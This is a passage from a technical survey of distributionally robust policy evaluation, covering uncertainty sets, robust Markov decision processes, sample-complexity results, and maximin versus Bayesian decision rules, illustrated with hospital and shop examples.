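The lowest possible reward may not appear in the data, so it has to come from knowledge of the problem. Policy C earned 1 in half of the old cases and 0.8 in the rest, so no KL set can push its guarantee below 0.8. But if C could earn 0 on some unseen kind of case, contamination of 0.1 lowers its guarantee to 0.81, the same as A's, despite C's steady record. B's guarantee stays at 0.8 only because the example assumes that nothing can lower its reward.

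If rewards have no lower limit, any contamination makes the guarantee minus infinity. Rewards can be unlimited in this way when, for example, a shop loses money on every unit it cannot supply and demand could be arbitrarily high. Chen and colleagues use part of the data to find a region that holds nearly all the cases, allow contamination only inside it, and bound the effect of the remaining cases separately. The amount of data limits how much of the distribution the region can provably hold. With 1,000 cases used for this step and 95% confidence, their main bound can certify at most about 95.7%.

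Total variation treats any change to a case, however small, as a complete replacement. Suppose a hospital records temperatures in whole degrees, and the thermometers in a second hospital read half a degree higher. The two sets of readings share no values, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, even though the patients are identical.

### Moving cases a limited distance

Wasserstein distance is better suited to the thermometer problem. Kuhn and colleagues explain it by picturing each distribution as a pile of sand and reshaping one pile into the other. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance the sand has to travel, which is half a degree for the two hospitals. The ∞-Wasserstein distance replaces the average with the farthest that any of the sand has to travel, so a set of radius r lets each case move by up to r.

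A's robust value over these sets depends on where its failures are as well as on its success rate. Suppose each case has a score, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and A fails when the score is below 10. If every score can move by up to r, A's robust value is 0.9 − r/100, which is 0.8 when r is 10. If r limits only the average move, the worst distribution moves only the cases just above 10, since they need the smallest moves to become failures. The cases between 10 and 20 make up 10% of the total and need to move 5 points on average, so an average move of 0.5 points over all cases is enough to lower A's robust value to 0.8.

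Now suppose that A's failures lie in ten narrow bands, at scores from 5 to 6, 15 to 16 and so on, instead of all lying below 10. A still succeeds 90% of the time, and every KL set gives the same guarantee as before. But every score is now within 5 points of a failure, so A's robust value at r = 5 falls from 0.85 to 0.

Over an ∞-Wasserstein set, the robust value is the average, under P0, of the lowest reward within distance r of each case. Adversarial training, which trains image classifiers to withstand small alterations, uses the same quantity as its target. Over a 1-Wasserstein set, if the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the guarantee is at least the ordinary mean minus r × L. A's reward has no such L because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 10. In some problems the bound is exact but no single distribution reaches it. Distributions approach it by moving an ever smaller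 fraction of the cases ever farther.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that a Wasserstein set of radius zero around a sample gives the sample average. Once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two situations, the set gives the worst single outcome. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that the worst-case distributions between these extremes are more realistic than those from φ-divergences. In its tests with uncertain demand, the worst distribution under the reversed KL divergence broke into separate pieces, while the Wasserstein one looked like a plausible pattern of demand.

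How realistic the set is depends on how the evaluator measures distance. If the distance depends only on the situations, and the reward for each situation is fixed, then a set of any radius leaves out a market where the same customers respond differently. An ∞-Wasserstein set also leaves out a hospital with even one patient who is farther than the radius from everyone in the data.

An older approach defines the set by summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, instead of by distance. Kuhn and colleagues object that very different distributions can share these statistics, so these moment sets always include implausible ones. The evenly spread scores have a mean of 50 and a variance of about 833. A distribution with the same mean and variance can put 34% of the cases just below 10 and the rest near 71, which gives A a robust value of 0.66. More data would make the estimates of the mean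 and variance more precise but would not raise that guarantee.

### A finite list of environments

Evaluators often have several test environments, P1 to Pk, and no radius. They score the policy in each one and report the lowest average. This number also holds for every mixture of the environments. Let a mixture draw each case from environment i with probability λi. Averages are linear in the distribution, so

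V(π, λ1P1 + … + λkPk) = λ1V(π, P1) + … + λkV(π, Pk) ≥ the lowest V(π, Pi).

A mixture's value is never below the lowest value among its environments, and it equals that value when all the weight is on the environment that has it. The infimum over all mixtures is therefore the lowest value on the list. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows the corresponding result for losses. If model A succeeds 95% of the time at one hospital and 85% at another, its expected success rate is at least 85% for any mix of their patients.

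The guarantee covers only mixtures of the listed environments. Under any other distribution, some reward function averages less than it does in every listed environment, because a plane can separate a point from a convex set that does not contain it. A policy may still do well under such a distribution, but its scores on the listed environments cannot prove that it will.

A mixture also contains only cases that appear in the original environments. If one hospital treats only 40-year-olds and another only 80-year-olds, a mixture of the two contains both groups but no 60-year-olds. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that someone with a model of how the environments arise could instead interpolate its parameters, such as the average age. The proof does not apply to this interpolation, since a policy can do well at 40 and at 80 and badly at 60.

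*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) extends the mixtures by allowing weights to be slightly negative, as long as they still sum to 1. With a minimum weight of −0.5, A's score across the two hospitals is 1.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.8. This is more cautious than 0.85, but negative weights can produce negative probabilities, and the score then doesn't correspond to any possible hospital. The score penalizes uneven performance but doesn't guarantee anything about performance at a new hospital.

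*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) extends the result for mixtures to regret, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best available one, in settings where the mix of covariates is the same everywhere. It also shows a problem with lists whose environments differ in difficulty, using an example in which the predictor with the lowest maximum squared error is the one that fits the noisiest environment. A worst-case score over a list can likewise reflect the one environment where every policy does badly.

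### Letting only some parts shift

Much of the guarantee from a KL set on the joint distribution of customers and responses needlessly covers harmless shifts. The alternative is to fix the parts of the distribution that will stay the same and let only the others vary.

Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, let the distribution of chosen covariates shift by a limited amount and hold the rewards given those covariates fixed. Their example is the age of diabetic patients, which may differ between a large city hospital and a small rural one. Without a limit on the shift, the worst distribution would contain only the age group with the lowest average reward. Wang and colleagues let only the responses shift. They find the worst case for the rewards at each value of the covariates, then average these worst cases over the fixed distribution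 of covariates.

Mu and colleagues use separate KL radii for the rewards and the mix of contexts. They first replace the average reward for each combination of context and action with its worst case within the reward radius. Then they find the mix of contexts, within its own radius, that makes the average of those worst-case rewards lowest. Each step uses the KL dual, so the calculation has one unknown for each combination and one more for the mix.

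The table applies these sets to the phone example, with one column of results for each version of A. The last row gives A's true value in the new market, where only the share of phone customers has changed.

| What may shift | A succeeds with 90% of both groups | A succeeds with 80% of phone customers, 100% of others |
|---|---|---|
| Everything jointly, radius 0.368 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Customer mix only, radius 0.368 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
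| Responses only, radius 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Mix, radius 0.368, and responses, radius 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.767 |
| True value in the new market | 0.900 | 0.820 |

With the mix-only set, the guarantee equals the true value in both columns. The guarantee in the first column would stay at 0.9 even if the set had to cover shifts in seven irrelevant features. The mix-only set also gives different scores to two versions of A that score the same under every joint KL set.

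These gains depend on holding the right part of the distribution fixed. Suppose the mix of customers stays the same but their responses change, and A now succeeds with only 70% of each group. The mix-only set still gives 0.9 in the first column, and increasing its radius would not help, because every distribution in it has the old responses. The second column shows the opposite error. If only responses may shift, A's guarantee is 0.871, but its reward is 0.82 once phone customers make up 90% of the market. A joint set with too small a radius can at least be enlarged until it covers either change.

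Whether a shift counts as a change in the mix or in the responses also depends on what the shop records. If the shop had never recorded how customers order, the second version of A would appear to fall from 0.9 to 0.82 among customers with identical records. This would look like a change in responses, and a set that varied only the recorded covariates would not include it.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the data more finely. They ask how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors at another hospital ordered a certain test more or less often for the same kinds of patients. The evaluator fixes the distribution of ages and medical histories and lets only the test orders vary given those traits. When they allowed all the covariates of a real diagnostic model to shift, the worst 60% of the sample had a very different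 age distribution from the whole. When they let only the test orders shift, the age distribution stayed the same. They note that the method can only change how often recorded events occur, so an evaluator cannot use data from an emergency department to learn how a model would do in intensive care.

### Finding the shift at which a policy fails

An evaluator who cannot choose a size for the set can instead report the policy's stability, such as the KL shift of 0.044 that lowers A to 0.8. This also works for other kinds of set.

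For subpopulations, Li and colleagues use α*, the smallest share α of the population for which the worst-case result is still acceptable. A lower α* means a more robust policy. With a threshold of 0.8 and groups defined by outcomes, A's α* is 0.5, so it averages at least 0.8 in any group that makes up at least half the population, but less in some smaller groups. If groups are defined by how customers order, α* is 0 for both versions of A, because both average at least 0.8 with each kind of customer.

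Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the stability of a statistical finding, such as a positive difference between two treatments. They find the smallest KL divergence D at which the difference becomes zero and report the s-value, exp(−D), which lies between 0 and 1. Values near 1 mean a tiny shift would overturn the finding, and from experience they treat anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability. For a mean, the s-value is the minimum of E_P0[exp(λZ)] over all numbers λ, where Z is the quantity with that mean. Taking Z as A's reward minus 0.8 gives an s-value of 0.957 for the finding that A beats B.

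They also calculate the s-value when only one named variable can shift. If A does equally well with both kinds of customer, no change in the mix can bring it down to 0.8, and the s-value is 0. For the version that succeeds with 80% of phone customers, A and B tie only when everyone orders by phone. That takes a divergence of ln 2, so the s-value is 0.5. Both values are below 0.957, so the evaluator can conclude that a change in responses is the greater danger, and that data on how customers in the new market respond would be more useful than data on how they order.

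Gupta and Rothenhäusler use Anscombe's quartet to show how much an ordinary analysis can miss. Francis Anscombe constructed these four small datasets to have nearly the same regression line. All four have a slope of 0.5 and the same p-value, but the s-values for the sign of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers stability measures more intuitive than worst-case scores because the evaluator does not have to choose the size of the set beforehand. The evaluator still has to choose which kinds of shift to count, and then judge whether a shift of the reported size is likely.

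Most of these measures only reweight old cases, so a policy can look stable and still fail when instruments are faulty or records contain errors. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) allow cases to be moved as well as reweighted, and look for the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises a model's average loss to a set threshold. In the KL version, each case moves toward a nearby situation with a higher loss, and the cases with the highest loss after moving gain the most weight. The evaluator sets separate penalties for moving and reweighting. An infinite penalty on moving leaves only reweighting, as in the measures of Namkoong and colleagues and of Gupta and Rothenhäusler, while an infinite penalty on reweighting leaves only moving, which represents corrupted data. An evaluator who distrusts the new hospital's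 thermometers would set a low penalty on moving, and one who expects older patients there would set a low penalty on reweighting.

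## Decisions made over many steps

The sepsis policy makes a decision every hour, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next one. In problems like this, small shifts at each step can add up to a large loss, so an uncertainty set has to specify both how much any one step can change and whether many steps can change at once.

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system is in a state s, the policy chooses an action a and earns a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a next state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy that earns 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

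In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities P can be any member of a set U. A policy's robust value is still the infimum of its expected value over U, so the proofs of coverage and monotonicity apply unchanged. The infimum is harder to calculate, because changing P at one state changes the value of every state that can lead to it.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, a state's value is the current reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Richard Bellman's equation expresses this, and the robust version replaces the average with the lowest average that the set allows. For a policy that takes action a in state s,

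v(s) = r(s, a) + γ × inf over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′),

where U(s, a) is the set of candidate distributions for the next state. If the policy chooses its actions at random, the right-hand side is averaged over them.

For example, a patient's next state might be "improving", "stable" or "worse", with robust values of 10, 6 and 1. The nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the set allows 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.05 to 0.2. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, describes a quick way to find the worst distribution. The method first gives each state its lowest probability, which uses 0.75 in total. It then distributes the other 0.25, filling the lowest-valued states first, so 0.15 goes to "worse", which reaches its limit, and 0.1 goes to "stable". The worst distribution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its average next value is 7, compared with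 7.9 under the nominal probabilities. If the current reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the current state has a robust value of 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

For a KL set, the same step uses the dual formula for a single decision, with the value of the next state in place of the reward. If the problem has a last step, the evaluator starts there and works backward. Otherwise, they guess the value of every state and apply the equation repeatedly. If the guesses are wrong by at most e, the worst average is wrong by at most e, and multiplying by γ reduces the error to at most γe. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. With γ at 0.99, about 230 rounds reduce the error by a factor of ten.

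### Rectangular sets and ten steps

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate infimum over the transition probabilities for each state and action. Researchers picture an adversary who chooses these probabilities to lower the policy's expected reward. Taking a separate infimum is valid if the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others. A set of possible transition probabilities with this property is called (s, a)-rectangular.

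This makes evaluation tractable because the adversary never has to accept less damage in one state to do more in another. Lowering the value of one state never raises the values of the states that lead to it. The evaluator can therefore solve one small problem for each state and action instead of searching through every combination. The robust value is also the same whether the adversary must keep its choice for a state or can change it at each visit, which Suilen and colleagues credit Garud Iyengar with proving.

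The same freedom makes the guarantee more pessimistic. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.99. The reward is 1 if all ten succeed and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The policy's expected value is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If the success rate of every step may fall to 0.95, the robust value is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. If the rate of only one step may fall, the robust value is 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or 0.868. The difference is larger over 100 steps, where the expected value is 0.366 and the robust value is 0.006 if every rate may fall but 0.351 if only one may.

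*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) studies a rectangular set that produces the same numbers, in which the probability of each transition can grow or shrink by at most a factor of Λ. The worst average is 1/Λ times the ordinary average plus (1 − 1/Λ) times the average over the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of cases. When Λ is 5, failures can rise from 1% to 5%, and the formula gives 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.95 for each step.

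Whether 0.599 is too pessimistic depends on what causes the shift. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that rectangular sets assume every probability takes its worst value at once, which they say rarely happens. The objection is fair if the steps go wrong independently. But if a new hospital has sicker patients, every step may get harder for the same reason, and a set that lets the probability fall at only one step would leave out the true distribution.

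### Sets that link the steps

A coupled set restricts what can change together. The table applies several to the ten-step task.

| What may change | Robust value | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.904 | One ordinary evaluation |
| Any one step falls to 0.95 | 0.868 | Backward steps with a counter |
| Any two steps fall to 0.95 | 0.833 | Backward steps with a counter |
| The whole run, within a KL radius of 0.041 | 0.810 | The single-decision formula, applied to whole runs |
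| Either the first five steps or the last five fall to 0.95 | 0.736 | Two ordinary evaluations |
| Every step falls to 0.95 | 0.599 | Backward steps |

The counter comes from Mannor and colleagues, who let the adversary change the probabilities at most D times. For each state, the evaluator calculates a value for every number of changes the adversary could have left. At each backward step, the adversary either leaves the probabilities alone or uses one of its remaining changes. The calculation is still manageable, taking about D + 1 times as much work as one without the counter.

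They also give a way to choose D when steps deviate independently with known probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of deviating, their general bound implies that, with at least 95% probability, no more than two do. This bound is conservative, since the exact binomial probability of at most one deviation is 99.6%. Neither figure holds if the deviations have a common cause.

The KL set in the fourth row treats a whole run as one case. Its radius, 0.041, is the divergence needed to lower the success rate of a single step from 0.99 to 0.95, which would give 0.868 again. The adversary gets a lower value by spreading the shift over all ten steps, reducing each success rate to about 0.98, because small changes use very little KL divergence.

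The fifth row could describe a delivery route where rain makes the first half harder and dry heat makes the second half harder. A rectangular set would allow both halves to be harder at once. Listing rain and dry heat as separate environments avoids this. Finding the best policy for such a list is harder than scoring a given policy. Suilen and colleagues point out that the best policy may need to remember past states, since they contain clues about which environment it is in.

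For general coupled sets, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an example with only one action in each state, so the difficulty comes from the many linear constraints that link the uncertain probabilities, not from choosing actions. The hardness proof does not cover the sets the paper studies, which have a single constraint on the total deviation.

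Small differences in the rules can also make the best policy harder to find. Mannor and colleagues' counter works when the adversary can wait to see which states come up before using its changes. They prove that if the adversary must choose in advance which states to alter, finding the best policy is NP-hard, although it is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves that even this case is hard when the policy cannot randomize. In a task that never returns to a state, an evaluator can replace the harder calculation with the easier one, which lets the adversary wait. Such an adversary can do at least as much damage, so the resulting guarantee is valid but may be too low.

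*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a wider class, k-rectangular sets. Whatever the adversary has chosen at some of the states, its options at the others form one of at most k possible sets. The evaluator needs to track only which of these sets applies. For Mannor and colleagues' sets, this means tracking how many changes the adversary has left.

### Linking the actions within a state

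An s-rectangular set still treats states separately but can link the probabilities for different actions in the same state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) gives the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets demand be low after a large order and high after a small one, as if customers could see the order and act against the shop. An s-rectangular set can require the same distribution of demand whatever the shop orders.

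This restriction helps policies that randomize. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a policy chooses between two actions, each of which leads to a reward of 50 or 100. The adversary picks a number x between 0.1 and 0.9. The first action gives 50 with probability x, and the second gives 100 with probability x. A policy that always takes the first action has a robust value of 55, since the adversary sets x to 0.9. A policy that chooses by flipping a fair coin earns 75 on average for every x. If the adversary could see the result of the flip before choosing x, this policy would also have a robust value of 55.

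The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to randomize. Grand-Clément warns in his lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a random choice of treatment would be difficult to explain to medical staff. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state gains nothing from the link, because the adversary can ignore the actions the policy never takes. The guarantee can even get worse with Li and colleagues' sets, which limit the total divergence over all the actions in a state. With two actions and an average radius of 0.02, the adversary can use the full 0.04 on the action the policy takes. In the ten-step task, which has one action per step, an s-rectangular set still gives 0.599.

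According to Suilen and colleagues, an evaluator can calculate a fixed policy's robust value in polynomial time for both kinds of rectangular set when the sets are convex. The choice of distance still matters for exact answers. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proves that a standard algorithm quickly finds the exact value when the (s, a)-rectangular set limits either the sum of the changes in the probabilities or the largest single change. It also proves hardness results for other distances in the same family. An evaluator can still approximate the value for those distances, because each backward step reduces the error by a factor of γ.

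### When the best nominal policy has a poor worst case

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) prove in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that a policy chosen for the nominal model can have a much lower robust value than the best available policy. In a problem they construct, the shortfall is at least c/(1 − γ), where c is a positive constant. Because rewards have a fixed range, the values of any two policies differ by at most a constant times 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall grows at the fastest possible rate as γ approaches 1.

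The problem has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, left and right. The system starts in state 0, where moving left gives a reward of 0 and leaves it in place. Moving right gives a reward of −100γ/99 and leads to state 1, where moving right again gives a reward of 1. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in where this second move leads. Under the nominal model, the system stays in state 1 and can collect a reward of 1 at every step. Under the alternative, it returns to state 0 and must take the penalty again to get back to state 1.

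At γ = 0.99, the cost is exactly 1. Always moving right is the best policy under the nominal model, with a value of 99 − 1 = 98. Under the alternative, this policy loses 1, gains a discounted 0.99 and starts over, for a net loss of 0.01 per round trip. Its value is therefore −0.01/(1 − 0.99²), or about −0.50. The best robust policy is to stay in state 0, which has a value of 0 under both models, so always moving right has a shortfall of about 0.50. At γ = 0.999 the shortfall is about 5.0, ten times as large, which is consistent with the theorem.

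The theorem compares only worst-case values. In this example, the robust policy avoids a loss of 0.50 under the alternative model but gives up a gain of 98 under the nominal model. Moving right has the higher average value if the nominal model has even a 1% chance of being correct. This imbalance comes from the example's rewards. With a penalty of 2 instead of 1, moving right would have a value of 97 under the nominal model and about −51 under the alternative.

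### How much data the estimates need

In practice the nominal probabilities are unknown too, so an evaluator has to estimate them. Many theoretical results assume a simulator of the nominal model that can produce a random next state for any state and action. They give the number of samples needed to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. For an ordinary MDP with n states and m actions, the corresponding number is of order nm/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

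Early bounds for KL sets were far larger. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound contains the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves much tighter upper bounds, as well as lower bounds that no method can beat. These results depend on the radius δ, γ and p, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

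- When δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p, a KL set needs data of the same order as an ordinary MDP. At γ = 0.99, this requires a radius under 0.0001.
- From δ = 1 − γ up to ln(1/p), some problems need at least δe^δ/(1 − γ) times as much data as an ordinary MDP. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, that is about 11 times as much. Rare transitions can raise the requirement further, because the worst distribution may make them common.
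- Once δ reaches ln(1/p), the worst distribution always moves to the worst possible next state. The order of the data needed is then nm/p, whatever the value of ε. The evaluator has to see which transitions can happen but does not have to estimate how often they do.

The last case is the many-step version of a vacuous guarantee. The ten-step task has p = 0.01, so its robust value is 0 when every step has a KL radius of ln 100 (about 4.6).

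Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a total variation set needs data of order nm/((1 − γ)²ε²) times the smaller of 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, that is about a tenth of the data for an ordinary MDP, constants aside. The adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability δ at every step, so the advantage of starting in a good state soon disappears. The values of different states can then differ by at most about 1/δ instead of 1/(1 − γ), which makes them easier to estimate. A χ² set at the same numerical radius needs at least about 11 times as much data as an ordinary MDP. For s-rectangular KL sets, Li and colleagues reduce the earlier dependence on n²m² to nm, a 10,000-fold reduction with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

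Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, study a learner that can only act in the nominal environment and record what happens. They drop the convenient assumption of a simulator that can start in any state, so the learner may seldom visit the states that matter most under the worst distribution. For χ² sets, their upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed match up to logarithmic factors. For KL sets, the upper bound has an extra factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps. At ten steps that factor is about 10⁸⁷, so the bound gives little information about how much data learning with a KL set requires.

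Bennett and colleagues work with recorded transitions and a fixed policy, which is closer to the evaluator's problem. A simple average is not enough, even over records of the policy's own decisions, because the policy would spend its time in different states under the worst distribution. Their method estimates the worst-case values, how often the policy would reach each state in the worst case, and the cutoff for the worst cases at each step. The error in the robust value falls with the square root of the number of records, even if these three estimates improve more slowly, and the method provides confidence intervals. If some of these estimates are wrong, the result can still converge to a valid lower bound, though it may be lower than necessary.

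### Average reward without discounting

For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a warehouse or a network, the long-run average reward per step may be more useful than a discounted total. The usual contraction argument then fails because there is no discount factor γ to shrink the errors. If every state's estimated value is 5 too high, a backward step with γ = 0.9 reduces the error to 4.5, but an undiscounted step leaves it at 5.

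Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by measuring the difference between the largest and smallest errors across states. An error of 5 in every state then counts as zero, which is harmless because adding a constant to every state's value does not affect the average reward. They prove that backward steps shrink this measure if, under every distribution in the set, the policy can reach any state from any other and does not move through the states in a fixed cycle. For contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets, estimating a fixed policy's robust average reward to within ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The condition rules out models with a state the system can never leave, such as a patient's death.

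*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) covers KL sets and a related family of divergences. Its two methods need data of order nm × t²/ε², where t is the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the effect of the nominal system's starting state to fade. If the mixing time is ten times as long, they need 100 times as much data. One method converts the problem into a discounted one, and the other adds an "anchoring" state to stabilize the transitions. Both results require the effect of the nominal system's starting state to fade under every policy, and the radius to be small enough.

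## Arguments for and against ranking by the worst case

If the candidate distributions include the true one, a policy's robust value is a valid lower bound on its expected reward, and the dual formula or the robust Bellman equation can be used to calculate it. Neither fact shows that an evaluator should prefer the policy with the highest robust value. That depends on how to choose when the probabilities are unknown, which decision theorists have argued over since the 1940s. The main alternatives to ranking by the worst case are to average over the candidate distributions, minimize regret, or give the worst case only part of the weight.

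### Wald's maximin rule

Abraham Wald brought the maximin rule into statistics in work published between 1939 and 1950. The rule scores each option by its worst possible result and picks the option with the highest score. Sniedovich illustrates it in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* with three options and five scenarios. The last two columns below add each option's mean and its largest regret, the most it falls short of the best option in any scenario.

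| Option | Payoffs in the five scenarios | Worst | Mean | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 7, 1, 2 | 1 | 5.4 | 7 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 3, 7, 5 | 3 | 6.2 | 4 |

Maximin ranks option 1 first. Option 3 has a higher payoff than option 1 in three of the five scenarios, as well as a higher mean payoff and lower regret, but it ranks below option 1 because of its single payoff of 3.

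To rank policies by worst-case expected value, the evaluator treats each candidate distribution as a scenario and the policy's expected value under it as the payoff. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, trace this use of expected results to a 1947 paper by Wald. Sniedovich stresses that Wald's rule assumes complete ignorance, meaning that the decision maker knows the truth is one of the scenarios but has no idea which ones are more likely.

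### Ellsberg's urns

Anyone who obeys Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms chooses as if they had a probability for every event and maximized expected utility. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes bets on which many careful people break these axioms.

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the color of a ball pays $100. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but for either color they prefer to bet on the known urn. No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring the known urn for both colors implies that red and black each have a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, yet the two probabilities must add up to 1.

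In another example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg reports that a number of people, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking the principle over.

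A maximin rule for distributions can explain this, but one for single outcomes can't, because every bet pays $0 at worst. The share of black balls may be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Choosing the bet with the higher of these chances gives the usual choice in both pairs. The bets show that sensible people dislike unknown probabilities, but they don't show that this dislike is justified.

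### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, found axioms that lead to this rule. They consider acts, which assign a result to every possible state of the world. The results can be lotteries, so two acts can be mixed. A half-and-half mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of f's result or g's result. The axioms are:

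- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act whose result is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.
- Certainty-independence: f is better than g exactly when a mixture of f with a constant act is better than the same mixture of g with that act. A constant act has the same result in every state.
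- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The first four axioms are common in theories of choice. The standard independence axiom is stronger than certainty-independence because it allows mixtures with any act, not only constant ones. Ellsberg's urn, which holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Mixing the two bets half-and-half gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, while mixing the black bet with itself leaves the chance of winning unknown. The standard axiom requires indifference between these mixtures, although only the first hedges against the unknown proportion. Certainty-independence avoids this problem because mixing with a constant act provides no hedge.

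The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms except non-degeneracy if and only if there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks every act f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Non-degeneracy makes the set C unique.

In outline, the proof defines each act's score as the utility of the constant act that the person finds equally good. Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant to an act's utility in every state adds the same constant to its score, and that doubling the utilities doubles the score. Uncertainty aversion implies that the score of a sum is at least the sum of the scores. For any act, a separating plane then gives a probability distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its score and every other act's expected utility is at least as high as its own score. The set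 C contains these distributions for all acts, and an act's score is its lowest expected utility over C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, the axioms imply Wald's criterion. But C comes from the person's preferences, and the axioms don't require it to match the set of distributions consistent with the evidence. C may contain a single distribution, in which case the rule is ordinary expected utility. Someone who accepts every axiom can therefore still rank policies by their average.

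*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates the part of the ranking that is hard to dispute from the part that depends on caution. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if f's minimum expected utility over the set is at least as high as g's. Policy B always earns 0.8. If A's success rate is between 0.85 and 0.95, A is better in both senses. If the rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.95, neither policy is better under every distribution, and B ranks higher only because of the caution in the uncertainty aversion axiom.

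### Averaging over the candidate distributions

A Bayesian evaluator gives each candidate distribution a weight and ranks policies by the weighted average of their expected values. If A's success rate is either 0.9 or 0.5, and the lower rate has weight w, A's average is 0.9 − 0.4w. That is higher than B's 0.8 when w is below 0.25.

This average is the policy's expected value under the weighted mixture of the candidate distributions, so an evaluator who averages is again using an ordinary expected score, but for a distribution that allows for a shift.

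The weights also change with evidence from the new place. Suppose A's two possible success rates, 0.5 and 0.9, start with equal weight, so that A averages 0.7 and B ranks first. If A then succeeds in two out of two trials, Bayes' rule lowers the weight of the 0.5 rate to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.81), or about 0.24. A's average rises to about 0.806, and A ranks first. Under maximin, A's score stays at 0.5 after any number of successes unless the evaluator has a rule for removing distributions from the set.

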